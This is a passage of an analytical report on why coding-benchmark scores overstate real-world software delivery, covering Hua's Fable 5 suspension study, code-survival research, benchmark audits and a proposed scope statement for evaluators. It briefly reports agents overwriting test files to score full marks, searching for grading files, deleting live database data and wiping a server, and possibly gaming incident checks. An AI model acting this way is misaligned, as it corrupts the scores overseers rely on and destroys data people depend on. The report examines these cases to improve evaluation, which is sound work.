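Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access until 1 July. Most Fable 5 users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats those weeks as a natural experiment, because the same people kept working on the same projects and had not chosen to switch models.

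Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model. Hua used this line to find 297 developers who worked with Fable 5 in its first three days, and 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. For each pull request, Hua recorded whether the project merged it within seven days, then compared the two groups:

effect of access = change in Fable 5 users' merge rate − change in other developers' merge rate over the same dates

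Each change is the merge rate on days with Fable 5 minus the rate during the suspension. If a holiday slowed everyone down, it would affect both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove the effect. The full model also compares each developer's work only with their own earlier and later work.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may be zero. The developers didn't slow down without it. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

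Hua also studied ordinary upgrades by comparing 1,208 developers' work in the week before and the week after a new Claude model came out. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced.

| Outcome after an upgrade | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points | −1.9 to +1.8 |
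| Failed an automated check | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |
| Pull requests merged per week | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

The first three rows pool five upgrades. The last row pools six upgrades and compares developers who switched with others who didn't. None of the changes is statistically significant.

### How far the merge rate could have moved

The title of Hua's paper claims more than the suspension can support. During the suspension, the Fable 5 users got 91.8% of all their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about eight points. They also didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had it. It appeared in 82% of their model-labelled pull requests in the first three days but only 27% after access returned. On average, its share was 54 points higher than during the suspension. If projects had merged every one of those extra Fable 5 pull requests,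 the measured effect would have been about

0.54 × 8.2 points = 4.4 points

The upper end of Hua's interval is 4.3. The suspension therefore can't rule out that Fable 5 prevented nearly all the failures it had a chance to prevent. (The calculation is rough, because the 91.8% includes pull requests that don't name a model.)

The upgrades are more informative about the merge rate. Among developers who switched, the rate could have risen by about five points, and the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.2 points. But these developers chose when to switch, and something else may have changed in the same week. For example, a fault in Claude Code affected two models just after one of the releases.

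A merge is also weak evidence of quality in this sample. Hua checked 2,019 of the pull requests and found that 95% were merged by the developer who opened them and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. So the merge rate mostly measures whether developers were satisfied with their own agent's work, and an independent maintainer might have noticed differences between the models that these developers overlooked.

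Coverage is also low, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who opened pull requests during the suspension, 84 opened at least one that credited Claude.

Most of the time saved doesn't show up in the data either. Suppose Fable 5 writes the shop's refund function in one attempt, while Opus 4.8 needs three corrections that take an hour. Both pull requests get merged, and the saved hour appears in the data only if the developer uses it to open another pull request. The weekly count would include some of this, but its interval extends to a 10% gain, so it can't rule out an improvement that most companies would be glad to have.

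### What happens to agents' code after the merge

Other researchers have followed merged code to see whether anyone rewrites or withdraws it. Their results conflict.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) compared 1,560 commits (saved sets of changes) from each of five agents with the same number from people, all from pull requests opened in summer 2025. They checked whether every line a commit added was still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits stayed intact more often than any agent's, though the differences were small. They usually started from the first commit in a pull request, so some of the rewriting they counted may have happened during review, before the merge.

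*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that revert rates varied by agent. By Kraishan's measure, projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from the rate for people. No agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code, and Claude Code's needed the fewest.

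Those revert rates are much higher than Hua's. Of 5,878 merged pull requests by the Fable 5 users, only 17 (0.3%) were followed by a matching revert within 30 days, and the share was the same for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Hua looked for a later pull request that named the original by title or number. Kraishan looked for any commit with a revert-like message that touched the file the pull request had changed most. As described, that method would also count a revert of somebody else's work in the same file. Hua's method misses cases where a developer deletes the code without naming the pull request. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often agents' changes fail.

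In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as human ones, but corrected them, mainly to fix bugs, at a 49% higher rate. By contrast, *Will It Survive?* (2026) reported that agents' lines lasted longer than human lines in the same projects when each pull request counted equally.

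### Measurement choices that change the verdict

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalyzed the same code to see how much their earlier result depended on method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on lines from about 2,800 pull requests in 215 projects. Each result is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agents' and people's lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means the agents' lines last longer, and a ratio above 1 means they are changed sooner.

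For Devin, the estimate moves from one side of 1 to the other:

| Choice | One option | Ratio | Another option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts once | Each line | 0.90 | Each pull request | 1.19 |
| How to follow a line | By its line number | 0.99 | By its content, through moves and renames | 1.29 |
| Which pull requests to include | All, with at least five months of history | 0.90 | Only those with at least eight months | 1.70 |
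| Where the human code comes from | All projects together | 0.90 | The same projects | 1.06 |

The share of an agent's work that people rewrite depends on whether it is counted in lines or pull requests. Suppose an agent merges one pull request of 9,000 lines that nobody touches again, and nine of 100 lines each that people rewrite completely. People have then rewritten 9% of the agent's lines but 90% of its pull requests. Similarly, one pull request contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and developers changed only 4.8% of those. The eight-month rule excludes this pull request, which largely explains why the ratio jumps to 1.70.

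The treatment of uncertainty matters at least as much. Lines in one project often change together, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand independent lines would. Treating every line as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91 for Devin's first ratio. Allowing for the grouping by project widens it to 0.43 to 1.89. When the comparisons across all projects ignored the grouping, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner. Only three did when the comparisons allowed for it. When Rahman and colleagues compared code only within the same projects, none of the 22 found a difference. However, only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so these analyses could have missed even a twofold difference.

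Corrections are also hard to count, because somebody has to decide which later commits fix defects. Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis, sorting commits in two ways. Agents' code received fewer corrections than human code when keyword rules sorted the commits (a ratio of 0.68), but more when language models did (1.37). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the higher ratio deserves more weight because the language models' labels matched human labels far better than the keyword rules' did.

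Rahman and colleagues call the choices in the published studies defensible, but their own checks show that some are much better than others. In a sample they checked by hand, 36% of the changes found by tracking line numbers were real, compared with 99% of those found by tracking line content. Ignoring how the code is grouped by project is a statistical mistake. With the better choices, Devin's code shows no reliable difference from human code in how long it lasts, and code from the other agents, mainly Copilot, tends to last somewhat longer, so there is little support for the idea that agents produce throwaway code.

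People made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code. All of these pull requests date from before August 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since a line can stay unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it.

### Merged fixes that made nothing faster

Re-testing merged code answers the question more directly. *Merged, Not Measured* collected 1,262 performance fixes that agents had submitted to 582 projects, and re-tested 30 of the merged fixes to see whether the software got faster or used fewer resources.

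| Result of the re-test | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the claimed gain | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain, or worse than before | 9 |

With only 30 fixes, the true share that delivers could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The researchers also chose fixes that came with a change to the tests, which only 37% of all the fixes did. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the software does on inputs that the tests didn't cover. In the refund function, for example, the calculation might be faster but give a different answer for an order with a discount.

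Rejected fixes did worse. Only six of the 23 that ran delivered what they claimed. But the two success rates aren't comparable. The researchers chose the rejected fixes because they reported a measurement, and tested them in a short pilot, mostly on workloads that agents had built. The difference therefore doesn't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad.

The records contain little evidence that measurements influenced maintainers' decisions. Only 11% of all fixes included a performance test, and those that did were no more likely to be accepted. The agent's earlier record in the project mattered more. In one case, Devin claimed to have cut the time for a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it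 was opened. Neither reported repeating the measurement.

### Faster delivery and less stable releases

A company cares about the combined effect of all its changes. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) sums up DORA's research that year as showing better throughput with AI, but often with worse stability. The gain in throughput was new, as TechTarget reported that AI use had previously been associated with slower delivery. Harvey told the publication he wasn't surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

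DORA measures instability as a share of releases, so its figures understate the extra work when volume grows. If a team makes 40 releases a month and 5% fail, it has two failures to deal with. With 80 releases and a 7% failure rate, it has nearly six. InfoQ reported that volume grew that fast at Spotify.

A later DORA report, from May 2026, on the financial return on AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, followed by a rise, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Such a dip might hide gains in a study as short as Hua's, although the dip follows the adoption of AI tools rather than a change of model.

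These findings are correlations, and much of DORA's data comes from surveys of people who work in software. A team that already released carelessly might also be quicker to adopt AI. Google, which sells AI coding tools, has long run the programme, but Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, reported in November that the company is leaving.

Surveys in which managers blame outages on AI-written code are weaker evidence still. They record opinions about causes, and the dispute over Amazon's outages shows how far apart informed accounts of a single incident can be. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code and that code is exactly as reliable as the rest. Half of the outages caused by code would still involve AI-written code, and a survey could truthfully report that most companies had experienced one. A failure rate would need the number of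 releases as well:

failure rate of AI-written releases = AI-written releases that caused an outage ÷ all AI-written releases

Readers would also need the same rate for releases written by people. Before repeating a survey figure, they should check who paid for the survey, since a company that sells testing or monitoring tools benefits from an alarming result. They should also check who answered, because an executive may know about an outage only from a summary.

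### Why a better model may not change the count

One explanation is that benchmarks miss what matters. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, which supports this explanation in general but explains little of Hua's result. Hardly any independent maintainers took part in the merges Hua counted, so their objections could rarely have lowered merge rates.

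Another explanation is that organisations can't absorb the extra work. Harvey (2026) names code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders have to get past in *AI is an Amplifier*. That may well be true in large companies, where a better model could lengthen the review queue. But this explanation doesn't fit Hua's developers, who mostly merged their own work within half an hour.

People may also give better models harder work, which could keep the merge rate unchanged even if the models had improved. Hua looked for signs of this after the upgrades and found no significant change in the length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features. These are crude measures of difficulty, because a short description such as "Correct the refund total" can cover ten minutes' work or a week's.

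Hua favours a simpler explanation, that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic that Hua cites, more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. If both models succeeded on 90 of every 100 tasks, and on the other ten succeeded as often as they do on SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 would complete 98.0 tasks and Opus 4.8 would complete 96.9. The 10.8-point lead on the benchmark would become a 1.1-point lead at work, close to the 1.4 points Hua measured. If this explanation is correct, the benchmark may accurately measure the difference between the models on hard tasks, and a team that delegated more of those tasks would see a larger difference.

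Easy tasks and self-approved merges probably explain most of Hua's result, though the data can't rule out that harder work also played a part. A company could test for this by assigning each request to a model at random, so that neither model gets harder requests on average. But Hua calculates that detecting a three-point change in the merge rate after a model upgrade takes about 650 to 1,500 developers, far more than most companies employ.

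## What do existing guides ask evaluators to report, and what do developers publish?

Hua found that a ten-point lead on a benchmark may make little difference to a team's work. A buyer cannot foresee that from the score alone, so someone has to state what the test covered and what it left out. Guides from 2025 and 2026 ask evaluators to describe a test's limits, but only in general terms, and developers often publish less than the guides ask for.

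### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A spelling test has good construct validity if the teacher reports the result as spelling, but poor validity if the teacher reports it as writing ability.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its developer might use that result to support any of these claims:

| Claim | What else has to be true |
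|---|---|
| The agent's patches passed the tests on 80% of these tasks | Nothing |
| The agent can fix most reported bugs in projects like these | The tests accept good fixes and reject bad ones, and the tasks are typical |
| The agent can deliver most software changes | The patches would also survive review, access checks, release and daily use |

The benchmark proves the first claim, gives some evidence for the second and says almost nothing about the third.

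A related idea is external validity, which means that a test result also holds in real conditions. An agent that repairs a fault in a sandbox may do worse on a company's servers, where it has fewer permissions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

### What the guides ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. An international guide from July 2026 still linked to the draft, so NIST had probably not issued a final version by then. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that automated benchmark evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

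Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. Under the draft, evaluators should define what an evaluation is for (practice 1.1), share its details and data (3.2), and qualify the claims they base on it (3.3). The comment mentions no practice that concerns delivery steps.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. They ran 14 models more than 500 times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They also want claims to account for whether an agent will work alone or under human supervision, because 90% accuracy may be enough with supervision and far too low without it. This comes close to asking about delivery steps, since human review is one of them. When the researchers checked full records of agents' work on a customer-service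 benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups, urges NIST to require monitoring after deployment wherever AI systems are used for high-stakes decisions, such as those on housing or lending. NFHA had tried the draft guidance on models that recommend houses and found, by reading the raw output, that automated scoring had missed some of the errors. The letter also cites a November 2025 Guardian report about experts who found flaws in hundreds of AI tests.

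*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the clearest request that evaluators report what a test leaves out. The Network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The guide asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, state how much of it the test covers, and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". It also warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results or evaluations of agents, although the Network expects many of the practices to apply to agent evaluations.

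For agents, the Network refers evaluators to several other documents, including the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. They call a benchmark rigorous if both of these equivalences hold:

task validity: the agent has the ability ⇔ it completes the task

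outcome validity: it completes the task ⇔ the grader accepts the result

Both can fail badly. In the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the Princeton researchers used, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible, and an agent that did nothing passed all of those. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks.

The checklist's 13 items on reporting cover, among other things, public data and code, protection against leaked answers, the ability the benchmark is meant to test, the effect of known flaws on scores, and statistical significance. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Eight were published with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design, and none met every reporting item.

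*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a shorter guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks for the purpose of a test, the uses it is meant to inform, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals in nearly every case. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

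Evaluators whose benchmark ends with a patch could satisfy all of these requests without reporting that nobody reviewed or released the patch. The answers in the right-hand column are invented.

| Guide | Closest request to a statement of scope | An answer that names no delivery step |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, draft | Define the objective and qualify the claims | "The results apply to bug fixes in Python." |
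| International Network | State the scope and acknowledge excluded aspects | "We excluded other programming languages." |
| Zhu and colleagues | State the ability tested and argue that the test measures it | "The benchmark tests whether agents can resolve GitHub issues." |
| ISED | State the uses that the result should inform | "The score can help developers choose a coding agent." |

The Network's request would cover a full list of untested steps if an evaluator thought to write one. It would be odd for a general guide to require such a list, because the guide also has to suit multiple-choice tests of chemistry or law. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey of the literature, collects 730 recommendations on evaluation practice from 52 papers and sorts them into five stages of an evaluation, from design to publication. The groups of items it lists also omit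 software delivery steps. Somebody would have to write a list of those steps specifically for software benchmarks.

### What developers publish with their scores

In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models and reported their scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. Each company tested its own model and only partly disclosed the conditions. As Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, the scores did not come from one controlled experiment.

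Developers took most of their rivals' figures in the launch tables from other sources. According to their notes on method, Google and Meta both took rivals' DeepSWE scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and Google took other figures from the rivals' own announcements. OpenAI's table repeats whole groups of Anthropic's numbers, so Marie infers that OpenAI copied them. Marie doesn't object to quoting a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. But a company may tune the harness for its new model and then compare the result with an older or less carefully prepared run of a competitor's model.

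The same model can therefore get very different scores on what looks like the same test. These two benchmarks test computer use and task automation, but coding scores have the same weakness.

| Benchmark and model | In Anthropic's table | In Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

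Marie suspects differences in the benchmark's version, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring. She cites researchers who improved the results of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, by 10.7 percentage points with a better harness. The four DeepSWE scores span eight points, so a better harness might move the last model to first place.

Reuel and colleagues measured missing details on a much larger scale. They built a tool that combines public records of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of every kind. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers' records included 0.0% of these settings, compared with 16.6% in the outside groups' records.

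Those percentages may exaggerate the problem. The tool relies on a shared database, so it probably counts a setting as missing if a developer published it in a long document and nobody copied it into the database. Two other findings don't depend on the settings. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second figure to compare. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

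Readers would need these details to compare two models fairly, but even complete settings would not tell them what a test does not cover. Some benchmark papers, including the one on MLOps-Bench, state these limits, but a launch table that lists only a benchmark's name and a percentage omits them.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had refined and published, and asked other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and leaked answers. Progress had slowed by then, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

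The faulty tests mostly rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests required one particular implementation. In one task, from a tool that checks Python code, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered functions that the description left out. For example, one task is based on a fix to a mathematics library that addressed three reported problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

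OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the 59.4% rate of serious flaws among them does not apply to the whole benchmark. These flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, which the best models had almost reached.

Leaked answers had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` setting that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, could reproduce the human fix or exact task details for some tasks. Gemini once did so from a task's ID alone.

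The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive for the retirement, since a leaked benchmark can make OpenAI's rivals look better, especially open-source models. That may have played a part, but the published examples are specific enough for outsiders to check, and OpenAI's own model is among those implicated. OpenAI also examined SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, in a similar way. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. In closer checks, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by five engineers per task found 249.

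Tests can also be too lenient. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for requirements that passing patches had missed. One AI agent reads the task and the patch and writes a test for any requirement it suspects the patch violates. The test counts only if the human solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second agent agrees that the task required that behaviour. Across five coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE and both SWE-bench sets, 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) failed at least one such test. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

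AI models made many of the judgments in that study, and the method relies on human solutions that are sometimes wrong. Still, each rejection comes with a test that anyone can rerun. The results don't cancel out OpenAI's finding that tests reject good patches, because the two errors affect different attempts and may favour different models.

All of these faults concern whether the grader judged the patch correctly. Neither of OpenAI's audits lists the absence of review, release or monitoring as a fault. Secret tasks and flawless tests would make a score a more accurate measure of patches, but not of delivery, because they would not add those steps.

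### Would more caveats help?

More caveats could easily make reporting worse, because a buyer comparing six models looks at the chart and may never read two pages of conditions underneath. It is unclear how many readers of AI scores skip the conditions.

More is known about the burden on the people who write the caveats. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists take a lot of effort and duplicate work, and that few teams have adopted such documentation in the past. Their tool avoids this problem by collecting information that is already published, which works for settings such as answer length but not for limits that nobody has written down.

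A disclaimer can also become an excuse for a weak test. SWE-Lancer's developers could have accurately warned that scores may not reflect real-world performance, and agents could still have scored 100% by overwriting the tests. Zhu and colleagues accept disclosure only for flaws that developers can't avoid, and ask developers to estimate how much each flaw changes the results. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. For instance, an evaluator could fill every box on a form with a stock phrase.

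These arguments are good against long, vague caveats but much weaker against short, specific ones. Every benchmark leaves something out, so a general warning about omissions gives the head of finance no reason to trust one score less than another. If they learned that nobody had tried the agent's code from a customer's account, they could ask about that before the release. Readers without technical training need specific caveats most, because they can't work out what was missed from a description of the tests. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge such readers, since evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance.

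Other writers do sometimes repeat a study's limitations when they are clearly stated. In *Passing tests are not enough*, a short post for a company that sells coding tools, Baker (2026) repeated METR's caution that the gap in its maintainer study was not an upper limit on agents' ability.

Reporting which delivery steps a benchmark leaves out would also take less effort than reporting most other details. Developers have to report the harness, the settings and the number of attempts each time, because these can change with every model. The omitted steps stay the same until the benchmark's authors revise it, so the authors could list them once and every developer who publishes a score could copy the list.

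## How should an evaluator write down what a score leaves out?

A scope statement is a short text that an evaluator publishes with a score to tell readers which delivery steps the test graded, simulated or left out. It opens with the model, the harness, the benchmark's version and the date, because a model's score can change when any of the last three changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after a major upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. The nine fields that follow take about 120 words in total.

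### The nine fields

The evaluator first records where the task starts and ends. A SWE-bench task starts with a written issue, so somebody has already noticed the problem, judged it worth fixing and described it. The task ends with a test run. From this record, a shop's head of finance can tell that an agent with a high score never had to ask whether a refund includes the delivery charge.

The evaluator then gives each delivery step one of the four labels from the comparison of nine benchmarks: graded, simulated, possible but ungraded, or absent. The evaluator should list absent steps too, because readers seldom notice what a list omits. Some labels need a short explanation. Without one, a reader might assume that Incident-Arena tests an application's access rules, when it only checks that the agent stays within its own permissions.

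The evaluator should next record the agent's permissions, because an agent with full administrator rights may complete work that it couldn't do under a company's rules. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a disclosure card that covers the agent's permissions, the limits on its side effects, its handling of passwords and keys, and its rollback behaviour. The evaluator should add whether anyone could have undone the agent's actions. In most benchmarks someone could, because evaluators start each attempt from a fresh copy and can easily replace a database that the agent wipes.

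Human help includes hints, approvals and any choice among several attempts. The same disclosure card has an entry for the points at which a person approves an action, and the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting the agent's level of autonomy. Restarts also count as help, because an engineer at the shop would have to be awake to do them. In Incident-Arena, models sometimes refused tasks because of the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and the evaluators retried up to three times before recording a failure.

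A score can also include a second model's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that safety filters flagged requests in 26% of Claude Fable 5's attempts at FrontierBench, a set of 74 terminal tasks. Opus 4.8 took over when that happened, so Fable 5's score of 33.7% partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

The evaluator should report the grader's known errors, both wrong patches it accepts and correct patches it rejects, because a reader who sees only the score has no reason to suspect them. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of SWE-bench patches count as correct although they fail the developers' own test suite. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit found about 82 seriously flawed tasks, most of which reject correct patches. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on that benchmark, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed tasks. Either the flaws were less of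 an obstacle than OpenAI's reviewers thought, or the model knew details that the task descriptions omit, perhaps from its training data.

The evaluator also reports how long the result was monitored. SWE-bench does no monitoring after the tests, and Incident-Arena monitors for 180 seconds. Both would almost certainly miss a double refund that happens once a day.

The field for attempts and uncertainty should include how the evaluator combined the attempts. From the same attempts at InfraBench, Gao and colleagues gave Fable 5 a score of 77.8% when they counted perfect attempts, 83.3% when they counted tasks with at least one perfect attempt, and 89.2% when they gave partial credit. The field should also include missing tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which it calculates could change a score by up to 3.2 points. Reuel and colleagues also want evaluators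 to name the sources of uncertainty they did not measure, such as differences between graders.

Published papers often omit such details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) rated papers on how fully they describe their evaluations. Agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and classical benchmark papers averaged 0.66. None of the agent benchmark papers reported costs or fully specified the harness.

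Irreversible harm needs a separate count, because failing to restart a service and destroying customer records count the same in a pass rate. Gao and colleagues list risky actions separately, and their review flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands. Most of the flagged commands were searches for the grading files, but agents also deleted live data from a database and wiped a server to force it to rejoin its group. The evaluator should also report how many attempts somebody checked for harm. Gao and colleagues had command logs for 515 of 648 attempts, and warn that an attempt without a flag was not necessarily safe.

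Even a count of zero leaves some risk. If n independent attempts cause no irreversible harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 300 attempts without irreversible harm, the upper limit on the rate of such harm is about 1%. At that rate, an agent making 200 changes a month would cause irreversible harm about twice a month.

The write-up should end with the strongest claim that the score supports and the nearest claim that it does not. The unsupported claim should be one that a hurried reader would actually believe, such as that maintainers would merge the patches.

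### Two complete statements

The first example uses the SWE-bench Verified score that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The system card's passage on the benchmark gives the number of tasks and trials but not the harness or an uncertainty interval, so this report estimates the sampling error from the size of the benchmark.

> Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026. This is the average of five trials on 500 Python tasks, with a sampling error of at most about ±1.7 points. Each task starts with a written issue and ends with a test run, and only the code change is graded. The benchmark leaves out maintainer review, access control, business approval, deployment, monitoring and repair, and rollback. The agent worked without human help on a disposable copy of the code, but its harness and permissions were not stated. The tests reject some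 correct patches and accept some incomplete ones, and some solutions have leaked. Nothing was observed after the tests, and irreversible harm was not counted. The score supports the claim that Opus 5 can write patches that pass these projects' tests, but it does not show that maintainers would merge them.

The Incident-Arena statement uses GPT-6 Astra's average score across all five effort levels. The best level scored slightly higher, but it was identified only after seeing the results, so its lead may be partly luck.

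> GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 59% on Incident-Arena in October 2026, with a 95% interval of 43–74%. It made 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks, spread across five effort levels. Each task starts with a report of a fault and ends with checks on the running service. The benchmark grades monitoring, repair and whether the agent stays within its own access limits. The agent can also change code, deploy and roll back, but these steps are not graded. The tasks include no maintainer review or business approval. The agent had narrow permissions on a disposable system. Nobody helped it, but evaluators retried refusals up to three times. Programs monitored the service for 180 seconds. These checks accept a scripted repair and reject inaction, but some agents may have gamed them. The benchmark does not count irreversible harm separately. The score supports the claim that the agent can repair many injected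 faults in these applications within an hour, but it does not show that the agent would notice them.

### Three claims that go too far

| Overclaim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "The agent solves 60% of real software issues." | "The agent's patches passed the tests on 60% of 500 screened issues from 12 Python projects." |
| "The agent handles 59% of production incidents without an engineer." | "Told that something was wrong, the agent repaired the fault in 59% of its attempts at 20 test incidents." |
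| "GPT-5.5 is a better software engineer than Fable 5." | "GPT-5.5 solved more tasks on Senior SWE-Bench when style and design did not count, and fewer when they did." |

METR uses the 60% claim as its example of a naive reading. The issues in SWE-bench Verified are not a random sample of programmers' work, because each one needed a merged fix and usable tests. They are also fairly small. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in its earlier study of 18 tasks. If the gap METR measured for models up to September 2025 still held, an agent that scored 60% would get patches accepted on about 25% of the same issues, or about 36% after METR's correction for inconsistent reviewers.

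The incident claim could overstate or understate what an agent can do. The tasks were easier than a real incident because somebody had already noticed the problem, decided that it mattered and set up the agent's permissions. But Fu and colleagues deliberately aimed the tasks at weaknesses of leading models, so an agent might repair well over 59% of a company's routine incidents. The score can't establish this, because nobody selected the tasks to match the mix of faults that companies have, and 13 of the 20 tasks use the same chat application.

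Claims about which model is better can depend entirely on the grader. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel, publishes two scores for each model. The basic score leaves out a model's judgment of the code's taste and the parts of each rubric that concern design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports these results:

| Model | Basic solve rate | "Tasteful" solve rate |
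|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first by a wide margin on one measure and last on the other. A developer could accurately publish either result alone, so the statement has to name the grader next to the score.

### Why separate pass rates cannot be multiplied

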